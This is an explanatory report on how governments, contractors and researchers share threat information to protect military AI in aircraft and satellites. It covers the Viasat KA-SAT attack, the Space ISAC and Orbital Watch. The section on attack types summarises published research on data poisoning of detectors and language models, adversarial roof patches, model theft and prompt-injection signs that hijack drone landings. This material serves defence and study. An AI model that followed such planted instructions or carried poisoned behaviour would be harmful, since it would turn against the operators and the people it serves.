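# How governments, industry and cybersecurity specialists share information to protect military AI in air and space

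## What is shared, by whom, and what is different about AI in aircraft and satellites

Organisations that face the same attackers share threat information, meaning anything that helps a defender recognise or stop an attack. Banks, utilities and government agencies have done this in an organised way since the late 1990s to protect ordinary computer networks. Armed forces now need to do it for AI too, because military aircraft, drones, satellites and their ground stations increasingly depend on trained models that commercial companies build and often run. Attackers can target any part of these AI systems, including the model, its training data and the supporting software.

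Three groups each have part of the information about attacks on AI in military aircraft and satellites. Government agencies, especially intelligence services and armed forces, collect information about who attacks and how. Companies own or operate the systems and keep the logs. Cybersecurity specialists, who work at security firms, at universities or independently, find many of the flaws, often in software that anyone can download and examine.

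### One aircraft and the parties behind it

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed US fighters, shows how finely this knowledge is divided. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, General Atomics and Anduril each build an airframe, while RTX Collins and Shield AI write the "mission autonomy", the software that turns a task into manoeuvres. All four companies build to the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a common set of interfaces owned by the Air Force. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed the architecture, and the aircraft makers are responsible for fitting the autonomy software into their aircraft, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

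The Air Force's announcement names no image-recognition model, no supplier of training data and no cloud provider. An aircraft that recognises objects with a trained model would normally depend on all three, and the knowledge would then typically divide like this:

| Party | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Air force | Mission recordings, maintenance records, knowledge of where and how the aircraft flies | The history of how the model learned |
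| Main contractor (here General Atomics or Anduril) | The aircraft's design, integration tests, onboard logs | The inside of software it buys from others |
| Model supplier | The model's weights (the numbers that training sets), training code, test results | Results from real missions, unless the air force sends them back |
| Data supplier | Original images and labels, records of who edited them | Any view of the finished model |
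| Cloud host | Access logs and intrusion alerts from the training servers | An understanding of what the files are for |
| Intelligence agencies | Knowledge of what foreign services plan and which tools they use | The companies' code and logs |
| Outside researchers | Attack techniques, flaws in public models and software libraries | Access to the military system |

Even the names of the companies involved can be secret. In July 2024 officials disclosed that five companies were working on the mission software but, citing security, declined to name them. The Air Force confirmed that Collins and Shield AI were among them only in February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Until then, a researcher who found a flaw in a component that either company used would have had no official way to learn that it mattered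 to a combat aircraft.

### How attackers reach the AI

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, runs a centre to protect AI in national security systems and in the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the armed forces. The centre's page is titled NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* because some US bodies adopted "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI in autumn 2026. On that page, the agency defines the task as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks in more detail, by the type of AI, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Five kinds of attack matter most for aircraft and satellites.

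Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. An attacker might add photographs of tanks with a certain sticker, all labelled "truck", to a public collection. A drone whose model learned from that collection could then misread a real tank with the sticker. Such attacks are possible because military developers have begun to reuse public data sets and pretrained models, as Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoDetect*. They tested the attack at the Dutch research organisation TNO on a small set of 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. With 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, its success rate reached 52%, but the model's score on clean images fell from about 94 to 72 out of 100, which testers would probably notice.

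Language models look easier to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of malicious documents whatever the size of the data set. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that poisoning is a greater concern for a language model that summarises satellite reports than for the detector on a drone.

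An evasion attack alters the scene or image a model analyses, rather than the model itself, so that the model misinterprets what is there. For example, a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof can hide the vehicle from a drone overhead. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, laid patterned sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars. When the cars were filmed from the height of a ten-storey building, their detection scores were 20 to 34% of the normal value. In drone footage from 60 metres, the scores were 21 to 75% of normal. The detector was an old one, and the attackers had full knowledge of it. Patterned strips laid around the car worked better than roof patches in simulation but clearly worse in the real-world tests.

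In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested printed decals and detected no effect. However, the experiment was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate found in simulation, as it could only exclude rates above 13.3%. They also point out that most published evidence for such attacks is digital. People who receive a warning about a new pattern therefore need to know whether anyone has printed it and from what height it worked.

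Model theft gives an attacker the complete knowledge that Woo and Lee assumed. A thief can copy the model's file, or query the model many times and train an imitation on the answers. In war, an attacker can also recover the model from wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials said the small Nvidia computer in a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was unencrypted. Experts could view the terrain images it used for navigation, and said its code showed which kinds of target its makers had trained it to recognise. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also describes the recognition software as unencrypted.

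Stealing a model's weights is much harder when the thief cannot read them from memory. One way is to infer them from the power the chip draws while the model runs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of layers in the model. Its authors know of no earlier attack that recovered every layer of a realistic model from this kind of device.

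Prompt injection means putting instructions into the material that a language-based model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. For a drone, that material can be a sign on a rooftop. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tuned the wording, colour, size and position of such signs. In simulation, they hijacked 72.8% of a drone's emergency landings and up to 95.5% of cases in an aerial tracking task. On a real robotic ground vehicle, the rate was at least 87%. They needed no access to the model's weights, but they assumed that the attacker knew the operator's standing instructions to the model. A self-driving system ignored a sign with the word "Proceed" but obeyed it when the colours were changed. The attack works only on models that interpret text in images, so a simple object detector is immune.

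Supply-chain tampering corrupts something developers get from elsewhere. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, covers data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. Underhill (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems* that attackers put a back door into LiteLLM, a widely used AI development library, in March 2026, and that the altered packages stole passwords and cloud keys. Analysts at the security company Trend Micro concluded that the campaign reached LiteLLM by spreading through developers' tools and had not singled out AI. This was not an air or space case, but a company that wrote drone software with the same library would have been open to the same theft.

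### Five kinds of threat information

Defenders can share five kinds of information about these attacks. An indicator is a technical trace, such as a malicious address or the fingerprint of a tampered file. A description of methods explains how the attackers work. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, data or a model that an attacker could use. An incident report describes an event in which someone attacked, manipulated or stole an AI system, or in which the system caused a security breach. Good practice, called "best practice" in official titles, is tested advice on building, deploying and operating systems securely.

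| Kind | Air or space example | How long it stays useful | What it reveals about its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Fingerprint of a tampered model file | Hours to weeks | Little, beyond the fact that the sender noticed |
| Attackers' methods | Use of rooftop signs to divert landing drones | Months to years | Which attacks the sender is able to detect |
| Vulnerability | A detector that misses vehicles with patterned roofs | Until every copy has a fix | Which model the sender uses and where it fails |
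| Incident report | Account of a break-in at a supplier of training images | Technical details for weeks, lessons for years | The victim, its losses and its defences |
| Good practice | Advice to sign data sets digitally | Years | Almost nothing |

The lifetimes are rules of thumb from ordinary cybersecurity, applied to AI by analogy. They assume that an attacker can swap an address or rebuild a file in minutes but finds it hard to learn a new way of working. The security analyst David Bianco made this point in 2013 with a diagram he called the "pyramid of pain".

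LiteLLM is a useful check on the analogy. CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) reports that the tampered packages were available for about 40 minutes. Their fingerprints were therefore useful for blocking the download only briefly, but they remained useful for months for finding out who had installed the packages. In July the FBI was still warning that the attackers would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original intrusion.

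Advice is the easiest information to share because it reveals so little. In May 2025 the NSA, with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published recommendations on protecting AI training data, including digital signatures and records of where data came from. Readers could not work out from these recommendations which foreign operations the agencies had been watching.

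### Who may see what

Governments classify much of what their agencies know about attackers. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, US officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read it, a person must sign a nondisclosure agreement, need to know the particular information, and hold a security clearance, which the government grants if a background investigation finds that it can trust the person with secrets. A company needs its own clearance before it can keep classified material on its premises. Large contractors have clearances, but many small subcontractors and most university researchers do not.

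Agencies can warn uncleared readers of a threat by writing a less sensitive version of a report that leaves out how they learned of it. Suppose an agent inside a foreign laboratory reports that its engineers have defeated a particular detector with a particular roof pattern. The less sensitive version might advise readers only to test their detectors against patterned roofs. This protects the agent but gives the engineers who must do the testing very little information.

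Officials can also classify what industry finds. The same order lets them classify the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that relate to national security, as well as compilations of facts that are harmless individually. If a contractor's engineer discovers a flaw in an aircraft's AI model, the contractor may be barred from telling its own uncleared suppliers. Export controls restrict sharing even unclassified technical data about weapons with foreign nationals. DataIQ's *Successfully Enabling Data Sharing in the Aerospace and Defence Sector* quotes an unnamed participant as saying that where staff are unsure of the rules, "the safe answer is always 'no'".

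To share sensitive but unclassified information, defenders mostly rely on the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that senders use to mark how widely recipients may share it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol. Recipients may not share RED information with anyone else. They may share AMBER information within their organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves, and AMBER+STRICT information only within their organisation. They may share GREEN information with the wider security community but not on public channels, and CLEAR information with anyone.

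The labels have no legal force of their own, and no colour overrides a classification marking. A recipient who ignores a label mainly risks losing the sender's trust and missing future warnings. The labels can also keep information from those who could act on it. For example, an aircraft maker that receives an AMBER+STRICT warning about a recognition model must ask the sender before forwarding it to the company that built the model.

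### The ISAC model

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a membership body through which the organisations of one sector exchange threat information. In a 1998 directive, President Clinton encouraged critical industries to create such bodies, and the financial industry opened the first a year later. Members usually report suspicious activity to the center's analysts, who remove the member's name and compare the report with others. The analysts add context and a Traffic Light Protocol label, then circulate the result. Government agencies contribute warnings and may receive the anonymised reports in return.

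Removing the company's name from a report makes sharing acceptable to companies that don't want customers and competitors to learn of a break-in. This works best in a sector with many similar companies. If only two companies build a certain kind of aircraft, readers can tell that an unnamed report about a flaw in its recognition software concerns one of the two.

### What AI changes

When a researcher reports a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can often fix it by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update. A flaw in a trained model may lie in the data or be spread across millions of weights. The maker may have to find the bad data, retrain the model and test all of it again, and the new version may have weak spots of its own. Until then, users need ways to work around the flaw, such as a second sensor or a filter on incoming images. Liezenga and colleagues built a similar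 filter for training data. On their military images, it separated clean pictures from those with an added patch with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork.

Diagnosis is also harder. In the same experiments, the poisoned models often misclassified clean images as frequently as patched ones, so the researchers could not tell how much of the error came from the patch and how much from the false labels. A drone crew would find this even harder because it would have neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Reporting schemes developed around computer break-ins assume that victims can tell they have been attacked, but a victim whose model misreads a few trucks may not know.

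One commercial model may serve many systems. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighters and advanced aircraft, praised the common architecture because the best algorithms can go onto any compliant aircraft "regardless of the vendor providing the algorithm". A flaw in an algorithm could therefore affect every aircraft that uses it. A model used to analyse satellite images for an air force may also be used by an insurer or a mapping company. Those companies have no reason to join a defence or space ISAC, so they might never hear of a weakness that others had already found.

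A weakness found in one model may not exist in another. Shrestha and colleagues tuned their patches on two models and tried them in simulation on a range of others. The effect varied widely, and on each of the four object detectors the success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of a control patch of the same size. A warning about somebody else's model is therefore a good reason to run a test, but weak evidence of what the test will find.

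The most awkward change is that the details that make a vulnerability report useful can also help an enemy. A useful report on a weakness in a recognition model has to include the model and its version, the sensor, the height and angle of view, and the objects the model missed. An enemy can use the same details to learn what the aircraft can see and how to hide from it. Ukraine's experts needed a crashed drone to learn what its makers had trained it to attack, but a thorough report could reveal much the same information without a crash. The sender can remove the details, but an engineer at another company then cannot repeat the test, because results depend on the conditions. The printed-patch experiments, for example, produced different results with different detectors, heights and placements.

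## Space: the 2022 Viasat attack, the Space ISAC and the Space Force's Orbital Watch

On 24 February 2022, the morning Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian state hackers disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network that the American company Viasat had bought in April 2021. Ukrainian military units were among the network's customers. The attack did not involve AI, but it is still the space sector's usual test case for threat sharing, because a company, several governments and outside researchers each knew part of what had happened, and public records show roughly when each part came out. The Journal of Space Commerce's *What Viasat Taught the Pentagon* (2026) describes it as the defining case of a commercial ground system becoming a national security liability.

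### How the attackers disabled the modems

Viasat owned KA-SAT, but Skylogic, an Italian subsidiary of the previous owner, Eutelsat, still operated the ground equipment under a transition agreement. Independent distributors sold the service. The network had 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, an account of a talk that Viasat and the NSA gave in August 2023.

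On the evening of 23 February the attackers tried several times to log in to the VPN, the encrypted gateway through which administrators reached the management servers in northern Italy. Hours later they found a credential that worked. On one server they could then see how many modems were online, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, which covers the same talk. They used another server, which delivered the modems' software updates, to send a program that wiped them. Viasat's incident report, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), describes legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in the flash memory of many modems at once. The two accounts differ on whether the attackers used the normal update process, which matters to anyone who sends software to remote equipment. In 2022 Viasat had no evidence that they had, but according to the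 2023 account they went through the update server.

The attackers also flooded the network with traffic. Operators first noticed the traffic at 03:02 UTC, coming from modems inside Ukraine. From about 04:15, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes. At one point Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so disconnected modems could not reconnect. When staff stopped the flood, the attackers switched to keeping particular terminals offline.

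Accounts of the damage conflict. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* quotes Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired". Viasat's incident report says a factory reset would restore them. The company still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, because posting a modem was often easier than sending a technician. Thousands of the old modems never came back into service, according to The Record.

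How the Viasat attackers got in is still only partly explained. In March 2022 the company blamed a misconfigured VPN device, but seventeen months later its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said it still did not know how they had first gained access. He ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and said the company had considered whether an insider was involved. Other operators who wanted to fix the same weakness therefore had only a general idea of where to look.

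### Who learned what, and when

Viasat and Skylogic saw the modems drop off the network in real time. Viasat examined several dead terminals and established within 36 hours that something had overwritten their memory in a distinctive pattern, according to the abstract of the 2023 Black Hat talk *Lessons Learned from the KA-SAT Cyberattack*. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center joined in the early hours because it already had a working relationship with the company. Kristina Walter, who led the agency's work with defence companies, said the agency had expected attacks on contractors but not on a satellite internet provider.

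Viasat also lacked information about some of its own users. Some Ukrainian military units had bought their service from distributors, and a Viasat official told Air Force Magazine in March 2022 that the company did not necessarily know who such customers were or how they used the equipment. It learned that a large wind farm depended on the network when the farm lost its connection. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines malfunctioned. Foreign intelligence services that Colaluca had never dealt with began asking for hourly updates, so Viasat and the NSA divided the work, with Viasat talking to customers and partners and the NSA passing information to the rest of the US government and to allies.

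Reim reports in *Viasat Shares Russia Hack Data Via USSF Commercial Integration Cell* that Viasat's competitors got details through the cell, a small group of satellite companies that exchange information with the military in near real time at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. Operators outside the cell had to wait longer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency, and the FBI issued advice to satellite operators and their customers on 17 March, three weeks after the attack. Viasat published its incident report on 30 March but withheld the details of its countermeasures. Aviation Week's *Viasat Still Fending Off Cyberattacks On KA-SAT Satellite Network* explains that the attacks were still going on, which gave the company a reason for caution.

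The information that other companies could use most directly came from outside researchers at the security company SentinelOne, who studied the wiping program and named it AcidRain. Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* reports that they also concluded with medium confidence that it had similarities to an earlier program that the FBI had attributed to Russia.

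The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and others formally attributed the attack to Russia on 10 May, 75 days after it happened. On 21 March a White House official had said that the United States had not yet attributed it. Three days later the Washington Post reported that US intelligence believed Russia was responsible, as CyberScoop noted at the time. According to Walter, the NSA spent months on the attribution so that policymakers could use it for sanctions. Operators did not have to wait for the attribution to protect themselves, because the FBI and CISA had published defensive advice almost eight weeks before the announcement. CISA's *U.S. Government Attributes Cyberattacks on SATCOM Networks* (2022) shows that the agencies only added Russia's name to that advice in May.

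### The classified briefing

By mid-May 2022, US intelligence officials had briefed satellite company executives on the threat, including executives without a security clearance. Stacey Dixon, then the second-ranking official in the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, led the effort, and the FBI and the National Air and Space Intelligence Center gave the briefing. The Space ISAC, the space sector's information sharing and analysis center, arranged access for its members. Its director, Erin Miller, told a conference panel that officials gave a "significant number" of them a one-time clearance, according to the trade magazine Via Satellite (2022). Kevin Coggins, a Space ISAC board member, called the clearances unprecedented.

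The briefing let executives hear what the agencies knew, but the rules on classified information would have stopped them from repeating it to their own uncleared engineers. AcidRain could attack many kinds of small Linux device, so the potential victims went far beyond the satellite companies at the briefing. Niv David, cybersecurity director at Ericsson, objected from the audience: "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry." He wanted ISACs to publish far more, as CISA had begun to do.

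Miller replied that companies report attacks only if they can control who hears about them. Coggins partly agreed, saying that an official can tell a neighbour to fit a better lock without being able to explain why. Unexplained advice can work for modems, because an administrator can check a VPN without knowing which foreign unit is interested in it. It works less well for AI models, because engineers need the details of the attack to test them usefully.

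### What carries over to AI

The part of the attack most relevant to AI is its route through a management network. An operator updating a recognition model aboard a satellite or in a remote ground terminal also has to send the update through such a network. An intruder who controlled that network could put an altered model on many machines at once. This is an inference from how KA-SAT worked, as the 2022 attackers did not plant altered models.

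Operators would also be slower to notice that a satellite was running a slightly worse model, because it would stay online and keep sending results, whereas the modems wiped in the Viasat attack disappeared from the network.

Viasat has since taken over running the network and replaced its ground segment. In Via Satellite's *Three Years Post KA-SAT Attack, Viasat Exec Talks Lessons Learned* (2025), Phil Mar, chief technology officer for the company's government business, named sharing information with agencies and industry groups, including the Space ISAC, as one of the main lessons. He had no evidence that anyone had used generative AI against Viasat's network. But he worried that staff using the AI features that software companies keep adding to ordinary tools can unknowingly store sensitive material, even discussions of a network's weaknesses, in a poorly protected cloud. An analyst who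 pasted a restricted alert into such a tool could break the sender's conditions without noticing.

### Inside the Space ISAC

The Space ISAC was about three years old when it arranged the briefing. CyberScoop's *New Space ISAC plans to elevate the industry's awareness of cyberthreats* (April 2019) reported the plans for the center. Kratos, a maker of satellite ground systems, was an early backer. The center is a non-profit organisation in Colorado Springs. Its dues-paying members include satellite operators, contractors and universities, and partners such as government agencies receive some of its material for free.

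The Space ISAC's watch center turns raw reports into alerts. Via Satellite's *Inside the Space ISAC Watch Center* (2025) follows the center's director, Hector Falcon, through a working day. A small team in Colorado works from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and analysts in Europe and Australia cover the remaining hours. Falcon wants "three strikes" before he issues a report, meaning three pieces of information that support one another.

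Suppose a software maker announces a flaw in a program that steers ground antennas. The announcement is the first strike. The second is a link to the space sector, which the analysts look for by, for instance, finding out whether satellite operators use the program and what a break-in could do to them. The third is an actual attack on a member or another space company. Victims rarely volunteer that they have been attacked, so the analysts ask potentially affected companies in confidence, under the RED label of the Traffic Light Protocol, and pass on what they learn only with permission and without the company's name.

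The center sends the finished alert through two systems, one carrying warnings for people to read and the other sending technical data, such as malicious addresses, straight to members' automated defences. It bases its sharing labels on membership, so AMBER means members only and GREEN adds its non-paying partners. Members also discuss fixes and incidents in working groups. In 2022 Miller said the center issued three to five alerts a day.

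It is hard to establish how fast this works. Cyware, which sells the center its software, claims that average response times fell from 4–8 hours to 30–60 minutes, and that 60–80% of critical alerts now go out automatically. Even if these figures are right, the response times can't include the time it takes for somebody to notice an attack and report it.

Members do value the service. Norm Laudermilch, security chief of the satellite imagery company Vantor, formerly Maxar, said that it carries space-specific warnings that commercial threat feeds lack. His own 30-person team watches criminal forums. Several times in 18 months it learned of unpatched flaws early, and in some cases it fixed them before any attack. Through the watch center, smaller companies can benefit from that work without paying for such a team. However, Laudermilch is an enthusiastic contributor, and a company that found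 the alerts useless would be less likely to appear in a profile of the center.

Cyber or radio activity came shortly before both the invasion of Ukraine and Israel's strikes on Iran, and the center's analysts were tracking some of it. Miller acknowledged that they probably had the relevant information, but said no human could have connected it within minutes. The center is now trying out AI to do this.

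The Space ISAC's reach outside the United States rests mostly on memoranda of understanding. A memorandum signed with the Australian Cyber Collaboration Centre in June 2024 created its first foreign hub. According to AFCEA's *The International Growth of the Space ISAC*, the Australian partners hold joint exercises with the ISAC, study Chinese satellite navigation and are seeking money from the government of South Australia. The ISAC signed a memorandum with the French Space Command on 9 April 2025, Machi reported in *Space Info-Sharing Center Signs MOU With French Space Command*. That agreement is meant to combine the command's operational experience with the ISAC's threat monitoring, according to GovConExec's *Space ISAC, French Space Command Partner for Enhanced Space Security*. It is separate from a 2024 agreement with CNES, the French civil space agency. The EU Space ISAC is a different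 organisation.

### Counting attacks on the space sector

The center's analysts found about 105 publicly reported cyber incidents affecting space-related organisations from January to July 2026, according to its annual review, which Kratos published. March had the most incidents, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. Many claims by hacktivists, politically motivated hackers who seek publicity, were not independently confirmed.

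A figure of 400% circulated in June. *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (Bernstein, 2026) reported on a webinar at which Laudermilch, Vantor's security chief, spoke. Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying "we're operating at a tempo about 400% above" the pre-war level. He was describing the pace of activity as he saw it, and he gave no count of attacks on the sector.

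Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, searched hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources and found 407 cyber operations against the space sector in 2025. *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite* (Maldonado, 2026) notes that none of them targeted a satellite in orbit, because the weak point is on the ground. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports more than 67 operations by 25 groups during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran alone.

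| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 105 | January to July 2026 | Publicly reported incidents affecting space-related organisations | Space ISAC, in Kratos |
| 400% above pre-war level | By 23 June 2026 | Pace of activity described by one company's security chief | Via Satellite |
| More than 67 | June 2025 | Operations against the sector during one war | Via Satellite |
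| 407 | 2025 | Operations traced through hacker channels and other open sources | Poirier |

The Space ISAC's figure averages 15 incidents a month and Poirier's averages 34. The difference in method could account for the whole gap, so the figures do not show that attacks halved between 2025 and 2026. All the public counts also miss attacks that victims did not disclose, which are the ones a sharing body exists to learn about. The Space ISAC gives no separate number for attacks on AI.

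### Orbital Watch

The US Space Force began its own programme, Orbital Watch, in April 2025. The service's Front Door office, its single point of contact for space companies, runs the programme. Lieutenant General Philip Garrant outlined the plan's three steps that summer in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Aims to Share Classified Threat Info with Industry*.

In the first phase, the Space Force sends out general threat reports every quarter. The reports draw on the work of US intelligence agencies, but officials have cleared them for public release.

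The second phase would add a portal for companies to report threats to the government, which would share the reports with the sector without naming the sender. Garrant's main concern was that a hostile service could pose as a space company to collect warnings or plant false ones, so the Space Force intended to vet every participant, including those from allied countries. A planning team was due to start six months of work in August 2025.

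Sharing of classified information would come later. A company with cleared staff and premises could receive a warning about a specific threat to itself even if the government could not declassify the warning. The 2022 briefing offered this once, and the new arrangement would offer it on an ongoing basis, though to fewer companies, since Garrant spoke of those that already have clearances.

On that timetable, planning for the portal should have ended in early 2026. It is unclear whether the portal had opened by late 2026 or whether any company had received classified warnings through the programme, so the quarterly reports are the only part of Orbital Watch that anyone can judge. Meanwhile, the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates US spy satellites, has a new Cyber Protection Office with a budget of $250 million, according to Waterman (2026), in *NRO Official Details New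 Cyber Office With $250M Budget*.

### The two compared

| | Space ISAC | Orbital Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Daily alerts, some sent from machine to machine | Quarterly reports |
| Access to intelligence | Members' reports, government alerts, one classified briefing in 2022 | Declassified reports from US agencies; classified warnings planned |
| Cost to small firms | Membership dues | Reports cleared for anyone |
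| Trust | Sender decides who sees a report | Nothing to disclose in phase one; vetting planned for phase two |

A quarterly report is far too slow for sharing indicators. In the KA-SAT attack, for example, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline within about 45 minutes. A quarterly report can still be useful if it describes how attackers work or which kinds of company they have begun to study. But even if Orbital Watch had existed in 2021, it could not have warned Viasat of something the NSA did not expect.

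Private sensors sometimes give the earliest warning. When the communications satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in October 2024, a monitoring network run by Kratos detected the loss of the satellite's signal nearly 20 minutes before the Pentagon and a commercial telescope company publicly confirmed the break-up, according to MITRE's *Strengthening Space Economic Resilience* (2025). The network's lead over the Pentagon may have been shorter than that, because the Pentagon may have known before it made the news public. Even so, the case shows why the government would want a two-way portal.

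Cost matters because many space companies are small. Small companies dominate the British space sector, and many lack the capacity to make cybersecurity a priority, as NCC UK notes. Orbital Watch's reports are cheaper than Space ISAC membership, but companies still have to read them and work out what they mean for their own systems. The Space ISAC does more of that work for its members. Via Satellite's profile of the ISAC's watch center does not give the price of membership.

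Trust may be the Space Force's hardest problem, because Front Door belongs to Space Systems Command, the service's main buyer. Under the plan for phase two, a company would report a breach of its network to part of the Space Force, its most important potential customer. Other companies would not see the company's name, but the command presumably could. The Space ISAC avoids that conflict, but it asks companies to confide in an organisation that includes many of their competitors.

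### A proposal for smaller groups

Exercises that the Space ISAC held in 2021 revealed three barriers to sharing information. Participants misunderstood what they were allowed to share, saw little value in sharing it, and did not trust data from outside. In response, *The Role of Localized Communities of Interest in Standardizing Coordinated Responses* (Tsamis, Reed and Stilwell, 2024) proposes much smaller groups. Two of the three researchers work at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

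Each group would bring together organisations that do the same job or take part in the same operation. One example is refuelling in orbit, where the satellite's owner, the company that delivers the fuel and the tanker's operator act on one another's messages, so a forged message could cause a collision. The group would agree in advance on its vocabulary, a response plan and the "minimum viable information" to exchange in an attack, which is data relevant to the recipients and as harmless as possible to the sender. A shared tamper-evident record would let members check who sent what.

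The proposal has five levels of maturity. Members first list the data worth exchanging, then exchange it, then turn it into analysed information. At the fourth level, groups share with other groups, and at the fifth, they share the most essential information with the whole sector. They share less information as the audience grows. Tsamis and colleagues reject a single central store because earlier ideas for a "data lake" covering the whole space sector failed.

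This is a design, and its benefits have not yet been shown. It is attractive for AI because companies that use the same recognition model could agree to exchange only the model's version, the kind of failure and a test that reproduces it, without describing the mission. But in a group of four, members would have little anonymity. They would have to trust each other by name, and a company competing with the other three for the same contract may prefer to say nothing.

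### AI aboard satellites and in ground control

In its 2026 review, the Space ISAC treats AI as a tool for both attackers and defenders. It cites more than 22,000 samples of malicious software written with AI help, found between February 2025 and February 2026, and expects AI to help both sides find flaws faster. The review does not cover poisoned training data, stolen models or attacks that make a satellite's software misread an image. Its chapter on tampered developer tools is the closest it gets to covering attacks on AI, because companies that build AI also use those tools. Garrant's account of Orbital Watch does not mention AI.

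Some of the existing ways of sharing information would work for AI with little change. The watch center could send members the fingerprint of a tampered model file, as it could for any other malicious file, so that their defences could block the file.

Falcon's three strikes would not work well for weaknesses in the model itself. Suppose a satellite uses a trained model to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest to the ground, and a researcher finds a pattern that makes the model mistake a clear view for cloud. The first strike would probably be an academic paper, which may never appear among the software bulletins that analysts check each morning. For the second, analysts would have to know which members fly that model or a close relative of it, which companies and armed forces often keep secret. The third requires a victim, but an operator whose satellite has discarded the only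 pictures of an airfield has nothing left to examine. For such cases, the center could send a warning after one strike, with a test that members can run on their own models.

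## Aircraft makers and other US defence contractors: required reports and voluntary exchange

Companies in the Space ISAC decide for themselves what to report, but US defence contractors are required by their contracts to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if an intruder gets at restricted military information on their unclassified networks. The Pentagon also runs a voluntary programme in which contractors and government analysts exchange warnings. Officials designed both the reporting requirement and the programme to protect information on company networks, and the rules for neither mention AI.

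### The 72-hour report

The duty to report comes from a contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's rulebook for buying goods and services. Main contractors must include the clause in any subcontract that involves the defense information it protects, so it binds a small software company several levels down the supply chain as well as the aircraft maker.

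The clause covers unclassified but restricted information, which it calls "covered defense information". For an aircraft maker, this is mostly technical information that has a military or space use and whose distribution the government controls, including drawings, source code and data sets. The term excludes technical information that is already lawfully public.

A contractor must report any cyber incident it discovers that affects such information or a system that holds it, or that disrupts transport or supply services the government has designated as critical. A cyber incident means "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that compromise a system or its contents, or that actually or potentially harm them. Because potential harm is enough, a contractor cannot delay its report until it has proved that a spy copied a file.

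The contractor must work out which computers, accounts and files the intruder reached. It must file a report on DIBNet, a Pentagon website, within 72 hours of discovering the intrusion. It must send any malicious program it isolates to the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), never to the official who manages the contract. It must also keep copies of the affected machines' disks and any relevant recordings of network traffic for at least 90 days after the report, in case investigators want them. Investigators can also ask for access to other equipment.

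Under the clause, a contractor needs a Pentagon-approved digital certificate to file a report. The matching federal regulation, eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), instead requires an account on the Pentagon's procurement portal. A subcontractor with neither could lose part of its 72 hours to report while getting access to the website.

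### Who reads the report

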